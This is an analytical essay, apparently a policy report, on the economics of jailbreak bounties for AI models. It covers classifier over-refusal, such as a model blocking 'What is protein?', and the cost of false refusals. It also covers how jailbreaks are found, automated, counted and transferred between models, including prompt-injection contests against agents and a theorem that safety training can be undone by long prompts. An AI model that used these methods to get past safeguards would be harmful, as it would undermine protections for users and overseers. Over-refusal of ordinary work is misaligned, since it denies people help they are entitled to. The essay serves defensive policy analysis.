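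The margin for biology was even wider at first, and Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* gives "What is protein?" as an example of a question that tested how strict the filters were. Anthropic said it would otherwise have had to delay the whole model by weeks or months. That is a fair justification for people who wanted the model for something else, but biologists gained little from the earlier launch.

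Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company reduced the problem in August. It rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked experts to comment, generated new training examples and retrained the classifier. In its tests, about 85% fewer biology requests went to a weaker model. Anthropic says it checked that the new version still generally caught harmful requests, but doesn't say how many more the new version missed. Professional work on viruses and toxins remained blocked.

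F can therefore fall after a fix is released if the developer keeps improving it. Suppose the classifier in the example causes 100,000 false refusals a day for 60 days, and an update then removes 85% of them. At 10 cents per false refusal, the first year costs users about $1.06 million, compared with $3.65 million without the update. The developer has to pay for the improvement, and users may not be able to put much pressure on the developer to make it, because they can't easily tell how many of their refusals are unnecessary.

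### When to leave a narrow jailbreak alone

Once a developer has a report, it can't recover the effort that went into finding the jailbreak. It only has to decide whether to fix it. A fix costs more than it saves when

r·s·H < F

where r now includes the chance that the report leaks, and F includes the cost of building and running the fix as well as false refusals.

Suppose a narrow jailbreak could do $100,000 of harm, attackers have a 10% chance of finding and using it, and the fix would remove 90% of the harm. The fix then prevents an expected 0.1 × 0.9 × $100,000 = $9,000 of harm, which is less than the classifier in the example costs users in a day. For a universal jailbreak that could do $1 billion of harm, the same fix would prevent an expected $90 million, and a full year of false refusals would cost users far less than that.

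A developer that leaves a narrow jailbreak unfixed can still watch for accounts that use it, or add examples of it to the next scheduled retraining, when the extra cost is small. The developer should also check whether several narrow jailbreaks share a cause, because one change that stops twenty of them might be worth making even if each does too little harm to justify its own fix.

The Fable 5 fix fails this test if Anthropic was right about the weaker models, because H was then close to zero and the fix still caused extra false refusals. It passes easily if officials were right that the same method could unlock much more. Anthropic could largely settle who was right by running the method on difficult vulnerabilities that weaker models can't find and letting an independent tester publish the success rate.

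## Whether jailbreaks run out or keep coming

If attackers can replace a blocked jailbreak in an afternoon, fixing it prevents little harm, even if the fix works perfectly. The share of harm that a fix removes, s, therefore depends on how many other jailbreaks attackers can easily find. Google excluded jailbreaks from its bounty partly because it thought there might be infinitely many.

Whether the supply of jailbreaks is shrinking depends on whether one counts individual prompts or families of techniques, which are ideas that many prompts share, such as disguising the request or setting it in a story. A developer may block a famous prompt while the rest of its family still works. It may also make a whole family work so rarely that few attackers would have the resources to rely on it. For welfare, the most important number is how many universal jailbreaks an attacker would have the resources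 to find.

For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues at FAR.AI collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. Combining the techniques in every way the team allowed gives more than 100 million different attacks. The team tried 1,500 of these on several leading models and found hundreds of universal jailbreaks on some models and none on others. A developer that blocked a million of the combinations one at a time would leave at least 99% of them unblocked, but a classifier that learned to recognize a few of the 67 techniques might stop a large share.

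### How the stock changes

Let K be the number of working jailbreaks that attackers have at the start of a period. At the start of the next period, they have

K(next) = (1 − d)·K + n + m

where:

- d is the share of existing jailbreaks that fixes and retraining close;
- n is the number of new jailbreaks that attackers find or learn about;
- m is the number that new models and features open up.

Suppose attackers start with 200 jailbreaks. In each period, developers close 40% of them, attackers find 30 new ones, and new models and features create another 20.

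| Period | Jailbreaks at the start | Closed | Added | Jailbreaks at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 80 | 50 | 170 |
| 2 | 170 | 68 | 50 | 152 |
| 3 | 152 | 61 | 50 | 141 |

Attackers gain 50 jailbreaks every period, yet their stock falls by 29% over the three periods. It keeps falling toward 125, where the 40% lost each period equals the 50 gained. In general, the stock settles at (n + m)/d. If attackers had started with only 50 jailbreaks, the same gains and loss rate would have increased their stock to 80 in the first period.

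How often new jailbreaks appear doesn't prove whether defenses are working or failing. Reports of new jailbreaks may slow even when defenses are weak, because some people hoard the ones they discover, as The Spokesman-Review's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* reports.

A paid program can raise d, because developers can fix only the jailbreaks they know about. It can also lower n if a finder reports a jailbreak privately and the developer fixes it before any attacker learns of it. It has little effect on m unless testers get access to a new model or feature before release. The number of old flaws in OpenBSD fell partly because little of its code changed, whereas a new AI model can close old jailbreaks and also open new ones.

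### The case for an endless supply

A chatbot accepts any text, and the number of possible texts multiplies with every added word, so no developer can test more than a tiny fraction. Researchers in Italy got past the safety controls of 31 AI systems by phrasing their requests as poetry, according to The Spokesman-Review. One of the researchers, Piercosma Bisconti, said that almost any change of style could work the same way. If he is right, a developer that trains its model to resist poetry still has to deal with other styles.

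Harmful requests also overlap with harmless ones. A criminal and a security tester may ask for the same code in the same words, and training can't teach a classifier to tell identical requests apart. The developer has to refuse both people, help both, or find out who they are. Timm and colleagues had a similar problem writing test questions that were supposed to have no plausible innocent use. Outside experts largely agreed about the biology, nuclear and cyber questions, but disagreed about some of the chemistry and explosives questions, because legitimate work in those fields uses many of the same materials and methods.

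A mathematical argument goes further. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of a badly behaved part and a well-behaved part:

P = α·P₋ + (1 − α)·P₊

P is the probability that the model gives to each possible text. P₋ and P₊ describe the model's badly behaved and well-behaved parts, and α is the weight of the badly behaved part before any prompt. Safety training makes α small, but a prompt changes the weights because a language model continues a text in the manner of what came before. Each sentence in the prompt that the badly behaved part would be more likely to write than the well-behaved part moves weight toward the badly behaved part.

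Wolf and colleagues use a number β for how easy it is to tell the two parts apart. On average, each sentence drawn from the badly behaved part adds more than β to the logarithm of the odds in that part's favor. After N such sentences, the odds are therefore roughly

α/(1 − α) × e^(βN)

or higher. However small α is, these odds grow without limit as the prompt gets longer, unless α is exactly zero. Wolf and colleagues conclude that if safety training reduces a behavior without removing it altogether, some prompt can bring the behavior back.

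Suppose that β is 1 and that safety training has reduced α to one in a million. An attacker then needs about 14 sentences to reach even odds. If further training makes bad behavior a thousand times rarer, reducing α to one in a billion, the attacker needs about 21 sentences, which is seven more.

Wolf and colleagues prove similar results for models that begin every conversation with a protective instruction, for attacks spread over several messages, and for systems that pick the best of several answers. Their proof also gives a method for building the attack prompt, which worked when they tried it on the open LLaMA models.

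The theorem still leaves a developer with several options. It needs α to be above zero, which is realistic when safety training teaches a model to withhold something it knows, but a model that never learned the dangerous facts has nothing to withhold. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, mentions early evidence that developers can keep a model from learning such facts by removing certain material from its training data, though it is unclear how precisely they can target that material.

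The theorem also describes a model on its own. On a hosted system, the prompt must also get past classifiers, which can learn to detect a long run of sentences in the style of a badly behaved model.

Above all, the theorem shows that an attack exists, but not how much time or money an attacker would need to make one work on a defended system. Similarly, every safe has a combination that opens it, but safes are still useful because a thief doesn't have time to try every combination.

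### What it costs to find one

Timm and colleagues tried to measure this cost. They wrote 360 harmful requests covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber dangers. They tested 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 assembled by an experienced tester. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests about any one of these dangers.

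| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |

The costs are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what a real attacker would pay. The counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low, because the automated graders missed about 24% of the successful answers in a sample that people checked. The graders also didn't check the answers for accuracy, so the test doesn't measure how much the jailbreaks would help an attacker.

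Finding no jailbreak in 1,000 random attempts is statistically compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.3%. If those attempts were a fair sample of the 100 million combinations, as many as 300,000 combinations could still work, even against the best-defended models. An attacker searching at random would have to spend a lot to find one. The $14,200 figure is only a lower bound, but an organized group could easily afford that amount.

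The number of working jailbreaks also affects how much a single report helps. If 400 attacks in a large collection would work and an attacker tries attacks from it at random, blocking one makes the attacker's expected search about 0.25% longer. If only two would work, blocking one doubles the search. Paying for individual jailbreaks therefore makes most sense for a model that is already well defended. A developer whose model has hundreds of easy jailbreaks would do better to spend the money on another layer of defense, unless a report reveals a technique that many of them share. If half of the 400 attacks depend on one technique, blocking that technique also doubles the search.

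A new model can have fewer jailbreaks for one danger but more for another. Timm and colleagues found that the number of expert attacks that worked as universal biology jailbreaks fell from 10 on Grok 4.3 to zero on Grok 4.5. For the other four dangers, the numbers stayed about the same or rose. A bounty that paid only for biology jailbreaks would have missed the results for those four.

### Old jailbreaks on new models

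The best public evidence on how many jailbreaks survive a change of model comes from 0DIN, a bounty program for flaws in AI systems. 0DIN tests its catalog of known jailbreaks on newly released models. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 130 of them worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 (a 30% drop) and 11 on Fable 5 (a further 88% drop).

If 0DIN used the same catalog each time, these percentages are rough estimates of d. The long-run stock depends heavily on d. With 50 new jailbreaks arriving per model, the stock would settle at about 167 if each model closed 30% of the old ones and about 57 if each closed 88%.

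But Hall doesn't say how large the catalog is or whether it grew between tests. Opus 4.7 was vulnerable to most of the catalog if it contained 150 jailbreaks, but stopped nearly all of them if it contained 5,000. Anthropic also suspended Fable 5 before 0DIN had finished testing, so the count of 11 is a minimum. Some of the drop may reflect Fable 5's broad refusals at launch.

0DIN sells security products, which gives it a reason to emphasize that old jailbreaks still work. But the trend it reports is favorable to Anthropic, which makes it somewhat more believable. Hall is less reliable on the background, since he attributes the suspension to Pliny's jailbreak rather than to Amazon's report.

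Hall expected the count to rise once 0DIN could test Fable 5 again. The model has been available again since July, but no updated count seems to be public. A new test would be useful but hard to compare with the June one, because 0DIN would have had more time to test and Fable 5 would have stronger safeguards.

The 0DIN catalog also tracks only whether known jailbreaks keep working, not n, the number of new ones, which could rise even as old ones stop working. The time skilled people take to find a new jailbreak helps to estimate n.

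### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. It also recorded how long its experts needed to get past the biology safeguards on two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. The safeguards on the first system took 10 minutes to get past with a public attack. Those on the second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and the experts had to develop a new attack.

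The more recent figures are for cyberattacks. In 2026 the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every harmful cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute couldn't verify the final version, according to The Decoder. For GPT-5.6, released in July, OpenAI reports that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing, often within hours.

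| System tested | Type of danger | Time to find a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier of two systems, 2024–25 | Biology | 10 minutes |
| Later of the two, released six months afterward | Biology | More than 7 hours |
| GPT-5.5, 2026 | Cyber | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Cyber | Often within hours |

The rows aren't comparable enough to show a big improvement followed by a standstill. Biology is usually the best-defended area, and the institute suggests that a danger is easier to defend against when few harmless requests resemble it. In cybersecurity, a great many harmless requests resemble dangerous ones. With GPT-5.6, the institute's experts could also read the reasoning of the model monitoring conversations, see the exact wording of OpenAI's policy, and watch the classifiers' decisions in real time. Real attackers can't do any of this and would probably need longer.

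The experts are getting better too. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's team of attackers, said in *State of Jailbreaks* that each time defenders made progress, his team developed more sophisticated attacks. A defense that takes his team six hours to break in 2026 may therefore be stronger than one that took six hours in 2025. He called the measure rough and thought developers were still far from stopping determined attackers.

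OpenAI reproduced the jailbreaks that the institute had reported for GPT-5.6 and worked to block them before release. The institute still expects further testing to find similar ones, which suggests that the fixes blocked particular jailbreaks but left many related ones working.

Gray Swan's experience also suggests that finding jailbreaks has become harder. In its 2024 contest, contestants broke some open models from Chinese developers within minutes, while the best-defended models took up to about a day. Kahn reports that Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, now says developers have made their models substantially more robust. But he gives no time for 2026 to compare with the earlier ones, and contestants have moved from chatbots to agents, so this is an informed impression and not a measurement. A few months earlier, he had told The Spokesman-Review that determined people could still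 get around safety controls, "sometimes without significant effort." Both statements can be true because some models are much easier to jailbreak than others.

Adam Gleave of FAR.AI seems to have changed his mind in the same direction. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* describes him as fairly pessimistic, until recently, about defending AI systems against people determined to misuse them.

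This progress does not come automatically as models become more capable. When the UK AI Security Institute compared models in a public attack contest, differences in general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attacks (R² = 0.097). The institute attributes most of the improvement to the effort developers put into building and testing safeguards. If a developer stopped this work, d would probably fall while n and m stayed the same, and the stock would start to grow again.

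### When software does the searching

Attackers can automate the search for jailbreaks. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In another case, after a chatbot refused to give instructions for making a biological weapon, the institute's staff used a custom program to send it thousands of questions until it provided them (The Indian Express, *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*).

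The expected cost of finding a jailbreak is roughly

cost of one attempt ÷ chance that an attempt works

On Grok 4.5, 63 of 1,000 random attacks worked. Each jailbreak cost $58, so each attempt cost a little under $4. Automation lowers the cost of an attempt by replacing an expert's time with computing power, but better safeguards lower the chance that it succeeds. If an attempt costs a tenth as much but is a tenth as likely to work, the average cost per jailbreak stays the same.

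Programs that adjust each attack based on the model's last response can do better than random search, especially against strong safeguards. They also cost more to run, and Timm and colleagues did not test them. A program that sends thousands of suspicious requests is easier for a developer to notice than a person who sends fifty. If the developer keeps closing accounts, buying new ones raises the attacker's cost per attempt.

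Developers can run the same kind of search on their own systems without this obstacle. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of GPU time to look for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 before release. At an assumed $1 an hour, that would cost $700,000. With blocking turned off, the best jailbreak it found barely reduced the model's ability, from 83.6% of a set of cybersecurity tasks solved to 83.0%. With the safeguards on, the jailbreak succeeded on 10% of tasks at first, and on none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards.

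Yet the UK AI Security Institute kept finding universal jailbreaks for the same model within hours. Its privileged access helps explain this, but OpenAI had full access too. Even a very large automated search evidently missed jailbreaks that skilled people could still find.

This creates a tradeoff for a paid program. As with software flaws, r is highest for jailbreaks that common tools can find, but the developer can run those tools itself. Outsiders add most by finding jailbreaks the tools miss, for which r is lower. The best jailbreaks to buy are probably those that took skill to discover but are easy to find once someone has had the idea.

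### Estimating what remains

If two teams search for jailbreaks independently, the overlap between their findings gives an estimate of how many jailbreaks remain undiscovered. Ecologists use the same method to estimate fish populations. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

Suppose one team finds 30 jailbreaks and another finds 20, and that 6 appear on both lists. The second team found 6 of the first team's 30, or 20%. If it found the same share of all the jailbreaks that exist, its 20 are 20% of the total, which must therefore be about 100:

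total ≈ (30 × 20) ÷ 6 = 100

Together the teams found 30 + 20 − 6 = 44 different jailbreaks, so about 56 remain. This estimate is rough because both teams found only 6 of the same jailbreaks. The overlap could easily have been 4 or 8 by chance, which would put the estimated total at 150 or 75 instead of 100.

A more serious problem is that teams rarely search independently. Suppose there are 1,000 jailbreaks, of which 100 are easy to find with popular tools, and both teams use those tools. All their findings will come from the 100 easy ones. If one team finds 30 and the other finds 20, with 6 in common, the formula will still give 100, which is the number of easy jailbreaks and excludes the other 900. If the teams instead divide up the work, for example by attacking different topics, they will share few findings and the formula will give too high a total.

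This effect can be strong, as FAR.AI's results show. Timm and colleagues compared how often random and expert attacks succeeded for each danger on Grok and Gemini. The dangers ranked in almost the same order for both kinds of attack, with a rank correlation of 0.93 (1 would be a perfect match). The expert exploited the same weak points more effectively and did not find new ones. Part of the match is built in, because both searches combined the same 67 techniques, but real attackers and bounty hunters also learn from the same forums.

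The estimate also depends on what counts as the same jailbreak. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) gives a total of 448 distinct universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, which is the sum of the 63 random ones and the 385 from the expert, so the two searches had no successful attack in common. The formula would therefore divide by zero if applied to individual attacks, suggesting an endless supply. It would give a low estimate if applied to weak points, because both searches found nearly the same few. A developer using this method has to group its reports by cause first.

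An estimate that covers only the easy jailbreaks can still be useful if attackers search the same way testers do, because they will mostly find the easy ones. The estimate is a poor guide to what a well-funded group with its own methods will find.

### The missing duplicate rate

Overlap also helps estimate r. In the example, the second team rediscovered 20% of what the first had found. Ozment calculated the same kind of figure for flaws in Microsoft's software.

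AI developers receive duplicate reports too, but none appears to have published how many. Without that number, it is hard to tell whether r is closer to 20% or to 1%. The difference matters because, in the invented example from the first section, buying a report did net harm if r was below about 2.2%.

Some programs also have rules that hide duplicates. If only the first finder gets paid, someone who reaches the same jailbreak a week later has little reason to report it. Quick fixes also hide duplicates, because a later tester who tries the same idea finds that it doesn't work and never learns that it once did. A developer could avoid this by keeping an unpatched copy of the system for a small group of testers and counting how often they rediscover jailbreaks it has already bought.

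Even a good duplicate rate would describe testers, not attackers. The developer of a hosted model can observe attackers more directly, because people use the model on its servers. When it buys a jailbreak, it can search the past conversations it has kept for earlier uses of the same technique. If 5 out of 100 purchased jailbreaks had already appeared in the traffic of accounts seeking harmful information, attackers had found at least 5% of them before the reports arrived. Attackers would probably have found more of the 100 later, so r would be higher than 5%.

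## Whether a jailbreak for one model works on others, and who gains from buying it

A developer that buys a jailbreak usually fixes only its own models. If the same jailbreak works on a competitor's model, an attacker blocked by the fix can use it there instead. The purchase's value to society therefore depends on how often jailbreaks transfer and on whether anyone warns the other developers.

### What a transfer rate measures

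The transfer rate from model A to model B is

t = attacks that work on both A and B ÷ attacks that work on A

If 50 attacks work on model A and 20 of them also work on model B, the transfer rate t from A to B is 0.4. The rate from B to A can be very different. If 200 attacks work on B, the same 20 give a rate of only 0.1.

Researchers also have to decide when a jailbreak counts as working. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, collected ten answers to each prompt and judged success by the most harmful one. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) instead averages over several answers from the target model. An attack that works 20% of the time averages 0.2, but it has an 89% chance of working at least once in ten tries. Judging by the most harmful answer is right for an attacker who can keep retrying,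 while the average is better for instructions hidden on a web page that an agent reads once.

Measured transfer depends just as much on the judge used to decide whether an attack worked. In *ContextualJailbreak* (2026), 28 of 40 attacks developed on open models also worked on GPT-5 by one standard, but only 7 did by what appears to be a stricter one. Angell and colleagues found that weak judges often count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, even a useless one, and so greatly overestimate transfer. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (Helm, Liu and Yang, 2026) compared a judge that looks for refusal phrases with a language model that reads the answer. The language model counted fewer successes, but the two judges ranked 79 models in much the same order (rank correlation 0.87). A ranking of models by vulnerability is therefore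 easier to trust than any particular success rate.

### Why the same attack works on different models

In 2023, Andy Zou and three colleagues showed that attacks on one language model can work on others. Helm and colleagues start from this result.

Angell and colleagues tried to explain why a jailbreak for one model can work on others. A language model turns each prompt into a long list of numbers, its internal representation of the text. Models that learned from similar text tend to represent prompts in similar ways. If a jailbreak works by making one model represent a harmful request as it would a harmless one, it may have the same effect on a similar model.

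To test this, they applied 33 known jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests. They ran the resulting 10,329 prompts on each of 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They measured how similar two models were using 10,000 harmless prompts. For each of these, they listed the 100 others that each model represented most similarly to it, then measured how much the two lists overlapped. Because these prompts were harmless, two models didn't score as similar merely because they refuse the same requests.

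They then measured how well an attack's strength on one model predicted its success on another. Their score is the chance that an attack that worked on the second model had been stronger on the first than one that failed on the second, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. No pair of very similar models had a low score. Some dissimilar pairs also scored well, so similarity seems to be enough for transfer but not necessary. The pattern was clearer among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

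Similar models might share weaknesses for another reason, such as similar safety training. Angell and colleagues therefore took three pairs of models and made each pair more alike by training one model to imitate the other's answers to harmless questions. In the pair that changed most, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. Jailbreaks then transferred better in all three pairs, although the imitating model was never trained on the other's answers to harmful requests. This is fairly good evidence that similarity helps cause transfer, but it comes from open models without classifiers, the largest of which had 70 billion parameters.

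### Two contests for attacking agents

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports on a month-long contest on Gray Swan's Arena in March and April 2025. Nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules. The agents ran on 22 models and faced 44 realistic situations, such as handling medical records. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and contestants shared $171,800 in prizes. Some attacks came directly from the user, and others were indirect prompt injections.

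The organizers filtered the successful attacks with a stricter judge and tried the remaining 4,700 on 19 models, including some that had not been in the contest. A single attack per situation made models break their rules in 20% to 60% of situations. With ten attacks per situation, most models failed in nearly all of them. One template, with only the harmful task changed, worked in 45% to 58% of situations on three Gemini models and in 33% on models from Cohere and Meta.

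Attacks that beat well-defended models tended to work on weaker ones too. Models from the same developer also shared weaknesses. For example, attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet often worked on Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a second contest, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and, in most situations, keep the user from noticing. The organizers reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and on two that had not been in the contest.

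| Attacks that had worked on | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | At least 50% when repeated | 44% to 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | At least 12% | Up to 69% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 | 1% to 5% | More than 10% on every one |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25% to 64% on more vulnerable models |

Of the 2,679 attacks, 53% worked on Qwen3 VL and 2.5% worked on Opus 4.5. The 2.5% overstates transfer because the total includes 44 attacks that contestants had developed on Opus itself. If at least half of those 44 worked on Opus again, no more than about 1.7% of the attacks developed on other models worked on it.

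The attacks were also unreliable on the models they were developed on. When an attack works only about half the time on its original model, a 44% success rate on a different model is a small drop.

Only 44 attacks came from Opus, so the true rate could easily be 30% or 60% rather than the measured 44%. Contestants could also adapt an attack that had worked on one model before trying it on another, which makes transfer look more common than it would be if each model had its own attackers. The contests tested agents, so a jailbreak that extracts biology answers from a chatbot may transfer more or less often.

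The direction of transfer is still clear enough to show who would benefit from a bounty. Attacks that work on the best-defended developer's model will often work on other developers' models, so those developers would gain most from the reports it buys, while it would gain very little from the reports they buy.

One person can sometimes find a weakness that many models share. In the second contest, one person submitted all 63 attacks in the largest group of nearly identical attacks. That group worked in 21 of 41 situations and on nine models.

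### What classifiers change

A jailbreak found on a model without classifiers has only had to get past that model. To work on another developer's fully guarded system, it must get past both a different model and separately trained classifiers. If it has a 40% chance of getting past the model and an independent 5% chance of getting past the classifiers, its chance of success is 0.4 × 0.05 = 2%. The actual chance could be higher, because a disguise that works on a model may also work on a classifier built from a similar model.

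Angell and colleagues favor such classifiers for this reason. They argue that further safety training leaves a model's representations open to attacks developed on an imitation of that model, while a developer can inspect, adjust and replace a separate classifier.

Recent tests of guarded systems show little transfer to the strongest ones. In FAR.AI's comparison, none of the universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 was also universal on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. *JailBound* (2026) also found the least transfer to closed systems from Anthropic and OpenAI, and more to several open models. The ContextualJailbreak attacks that did well on GPT-5 by the study's looser standard succeeded much less often on two Claude models, averaging 16.2%, or 6.2% by what appears to be the stricter standard.

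None of these tests separates the effect of classifiers from that of better safety training. A developer could separate them by running the same attacks on one model with its classifiers on and off. The difference also affects how people describe jailbreaks in public. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic emphasized the strength of its classifiers when it disputed Pliny's claim to have broken Fable 5.

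A low transfer rate for public techniques is also weak evidence about new ones, because strong developers have probably trained their classifiers on the techniques that circulate in papers and forums. A jailbreak that wins a bounty for Fable 5 has beaten one set of strong classifiers, but nobody has published how often such jailbreaks work on a competitor's guarded system.

### What the buyer leaves out of the price

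Suppose a jailbreak report is worth 1 unit to the developer that buys it, because of the harm to its own users that a fix prevents. Four other developers are equally exposed, and the transfer rate to each is 0.4. If the buyer shares the report and everyone fixes the flaw equally well, the expected value is

1 + 4 × 0.4 = 2.6

If the buyer keeps the report private, it still gets its 1 unit, but the other 1.6 units of harm remain.

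If 1 unit is $50,000, a buyer that counts only its own gain will pay at most that much. A tester who needs $80,000 to cover the work won't start, even though the report would be worth $130,000 to the five developers together. The developers could fund the work by pooling their money. The first would contribute up to $50,000 and each of the others up to $20,000, the report's average value to them.

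If only half of the recipients act on the report, the total falls from 2.6 to 1.8. Each recipient also has to test the jailbreak, and in this example 60% of those tests will find nothing to fix.

The example adds up separate harms. This makes sense for hijacked agents, because one company's customers are safe only if that company fixes its own product. But someone who wants help making a weapon needs only one model, so if one company fixes its model, the attacker may just switch to another.

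If the four transfers are independent, the chance that the jailbreak works on at least one of the other models is 1 − 0.6⁴, or about 87%. Suppose every attacker tries all four and the models are equally capable. A perfect but private fix then prevents only 13% of the harm. If the jailbreak works either on all four models or on none, attackers have a 40% chance of finding another model it works on, and the private fix prevents 60% of the harm. The contests suggest that strong attacks often work on many models at once, so the true share probably lies between 13% and 60%. In both cases, a shared report that every developer acts on would prevent all the harm. In the formula, s depends on what other developers do as well as on the buyer's own fix.

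This also creates a problem for severity ratings. Anthropic's draft scale, published in July, compares a jailbreak with what attackers can already do using other tools, including comparable AI models. If reviewers at each company count what a jailbroken competitor can do, a jailbreak that works on every model will seem to add nothing to what attackers can already do. Each developer could then reasonably leave it unfixed, even though they could remove a real danger by all fixing it. Reviewers can avoid this by asking what attackers could do if every developer fixed the jailbreak.

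Anthropic's tests of weaker models during the suspension of Fable 5 made this kind of comparison. They did not show whether the prompt that got past Fable 5's safeguards would also get past other developers' safeguards.

### Models that nobody can recall

Once a developer has released a model's weights, people copy the files to their own machines, and the developer may not know who they are. The developer can publish a safer version but can't make anyone install it, and an attacker has good reason to keep the old one. Companies that run an open model for their customers can add classifiers, but these protect only the copies those companies run.

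Many users also fine-tune a model, which means training it further for a particular purpose, before they use it. *One Leak Away* (2025) found that information inside the original model can be used to predict with about 75% accuracy whether a jailbreak will work on a fine-tuned version not used to train the predictor. A jailbreak for a popular open model may therefore work on many of its fine-tuned versions, whose owners may never hear of a report sent to the original developer.

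However, a jailbreak for an open model may add little to the harm from deliberate misuse, because someone with the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing. Buying that jailbreak would prevent little harm, even if a fix were possible. A jailbreak bought for a hosted model is also worth less when an open model can give the same dangerous help.

Indirect prompt injection is different because the victim, not the attacker, controls the model and has good reason to install a safer version or limit what the agent may do. Dziemian and colleagues recommend building agents so that text from outside sources can't determine which actions they take. The person running the agent can make that change without the model's developer, so a warning can still help even though nobody can recall the model.

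The organizers of that contest published 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen but not on any closed model, and kept the rest of their collection private. This gives researchers attacks to study without exposing users of the closed models. It leaves people who run Qwen more exposed, since the developer can't update their copies for them.

### Proposals for sharing reports

People who find a flaw in several models usually have to report it to each developer themselves. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws in *FLARE-AI*, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The systems had between 7 and 53 questions, and only three accepted anonymous reports. The researchers found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models might have the same flaw.

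*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by some of the same researchers, proposed better ways for outsiders to disclose flaws. FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting form, builds on that paper and adopts its very broad view of what people should be able to report. It accepts reports of dangers that haven't hurt anyone yet as well as incidents that have. The FLARE-AI team consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations, and some of the experts tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had found.

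A person who finds a flaw answers at least six questions on the form, which produces a standard file that other organizations' software can read. The finder can download the file or send it to any of dozens of developers, government agencies and flaw databases at once. The system doesn't keep a copy, which reduces the risk of attackers breaking in and finding a collection of unfixed flaws.

The table compares this with other arrangements.

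| Arrangement | What is there to share | Who receives it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party disclosure | Flaws that outsiders find | Developers of the affected systems | Proposal from 2025 |
| FLARE-AI | A standard report on any kind of flaw | Recipients the finder chooses | Online demonstration; several organizations have agreed to connect |
| Second Gray Swan contest | Successful attacks on agents | Each participating lab gets attacks on its own models and on open ones; UK and US government institutes get all of them | Data sharing announced with the results |
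| Anthropic and the US government | Significant jailbreaks, patterns of misuse and new safeguards | Government agencies | Commitment from June 2026 |
| Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale | A common rating, without the technique | Developers and governments | Early draft |

FLARE-AI would solve much of the paperwork problem, but only if finders are free to send the report. Testers in Anthropic's and OpenAI's private programs sign non-disclosure agreements, so they may not be able to use it for the jailbreaks that developers pay most for. A paid program could fix this by letting testers warn affected developers or by promising to warn them itself. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster fixes.

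The contest has the opposite problem. It moves real attacks from finders to developers, but not always to those who need them most. A lab receives attacks on its own models and on open ones, and attacks that work on weak open models rarely work on strong closed ones. The 44 attacks that beat Opus 4.5 would be far more useful to Anthropic's competitors than attacks on open models. Under the rule, those 44 go to Anthropic and the government institutes, unless the organizers also count a successful rerun on a competitor's model as an attack on that model.

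Competitors might not agree to swap equal numbers of jailbreaks. If Anthropic gave another developer ten attacks on Opus and 60% of them worked on that developer's model, the developer would learn of six weaknesses. If the developer gave ten in return and 3% worked on Opus, Anthropic would learn of 0.3 on average. The better-defended company has little reason to accept that trade, though it may still want the others to fix their models if it expects governments to restrict the whole industry after a serious attack. The other developers could offer money instead of jailbreaks.

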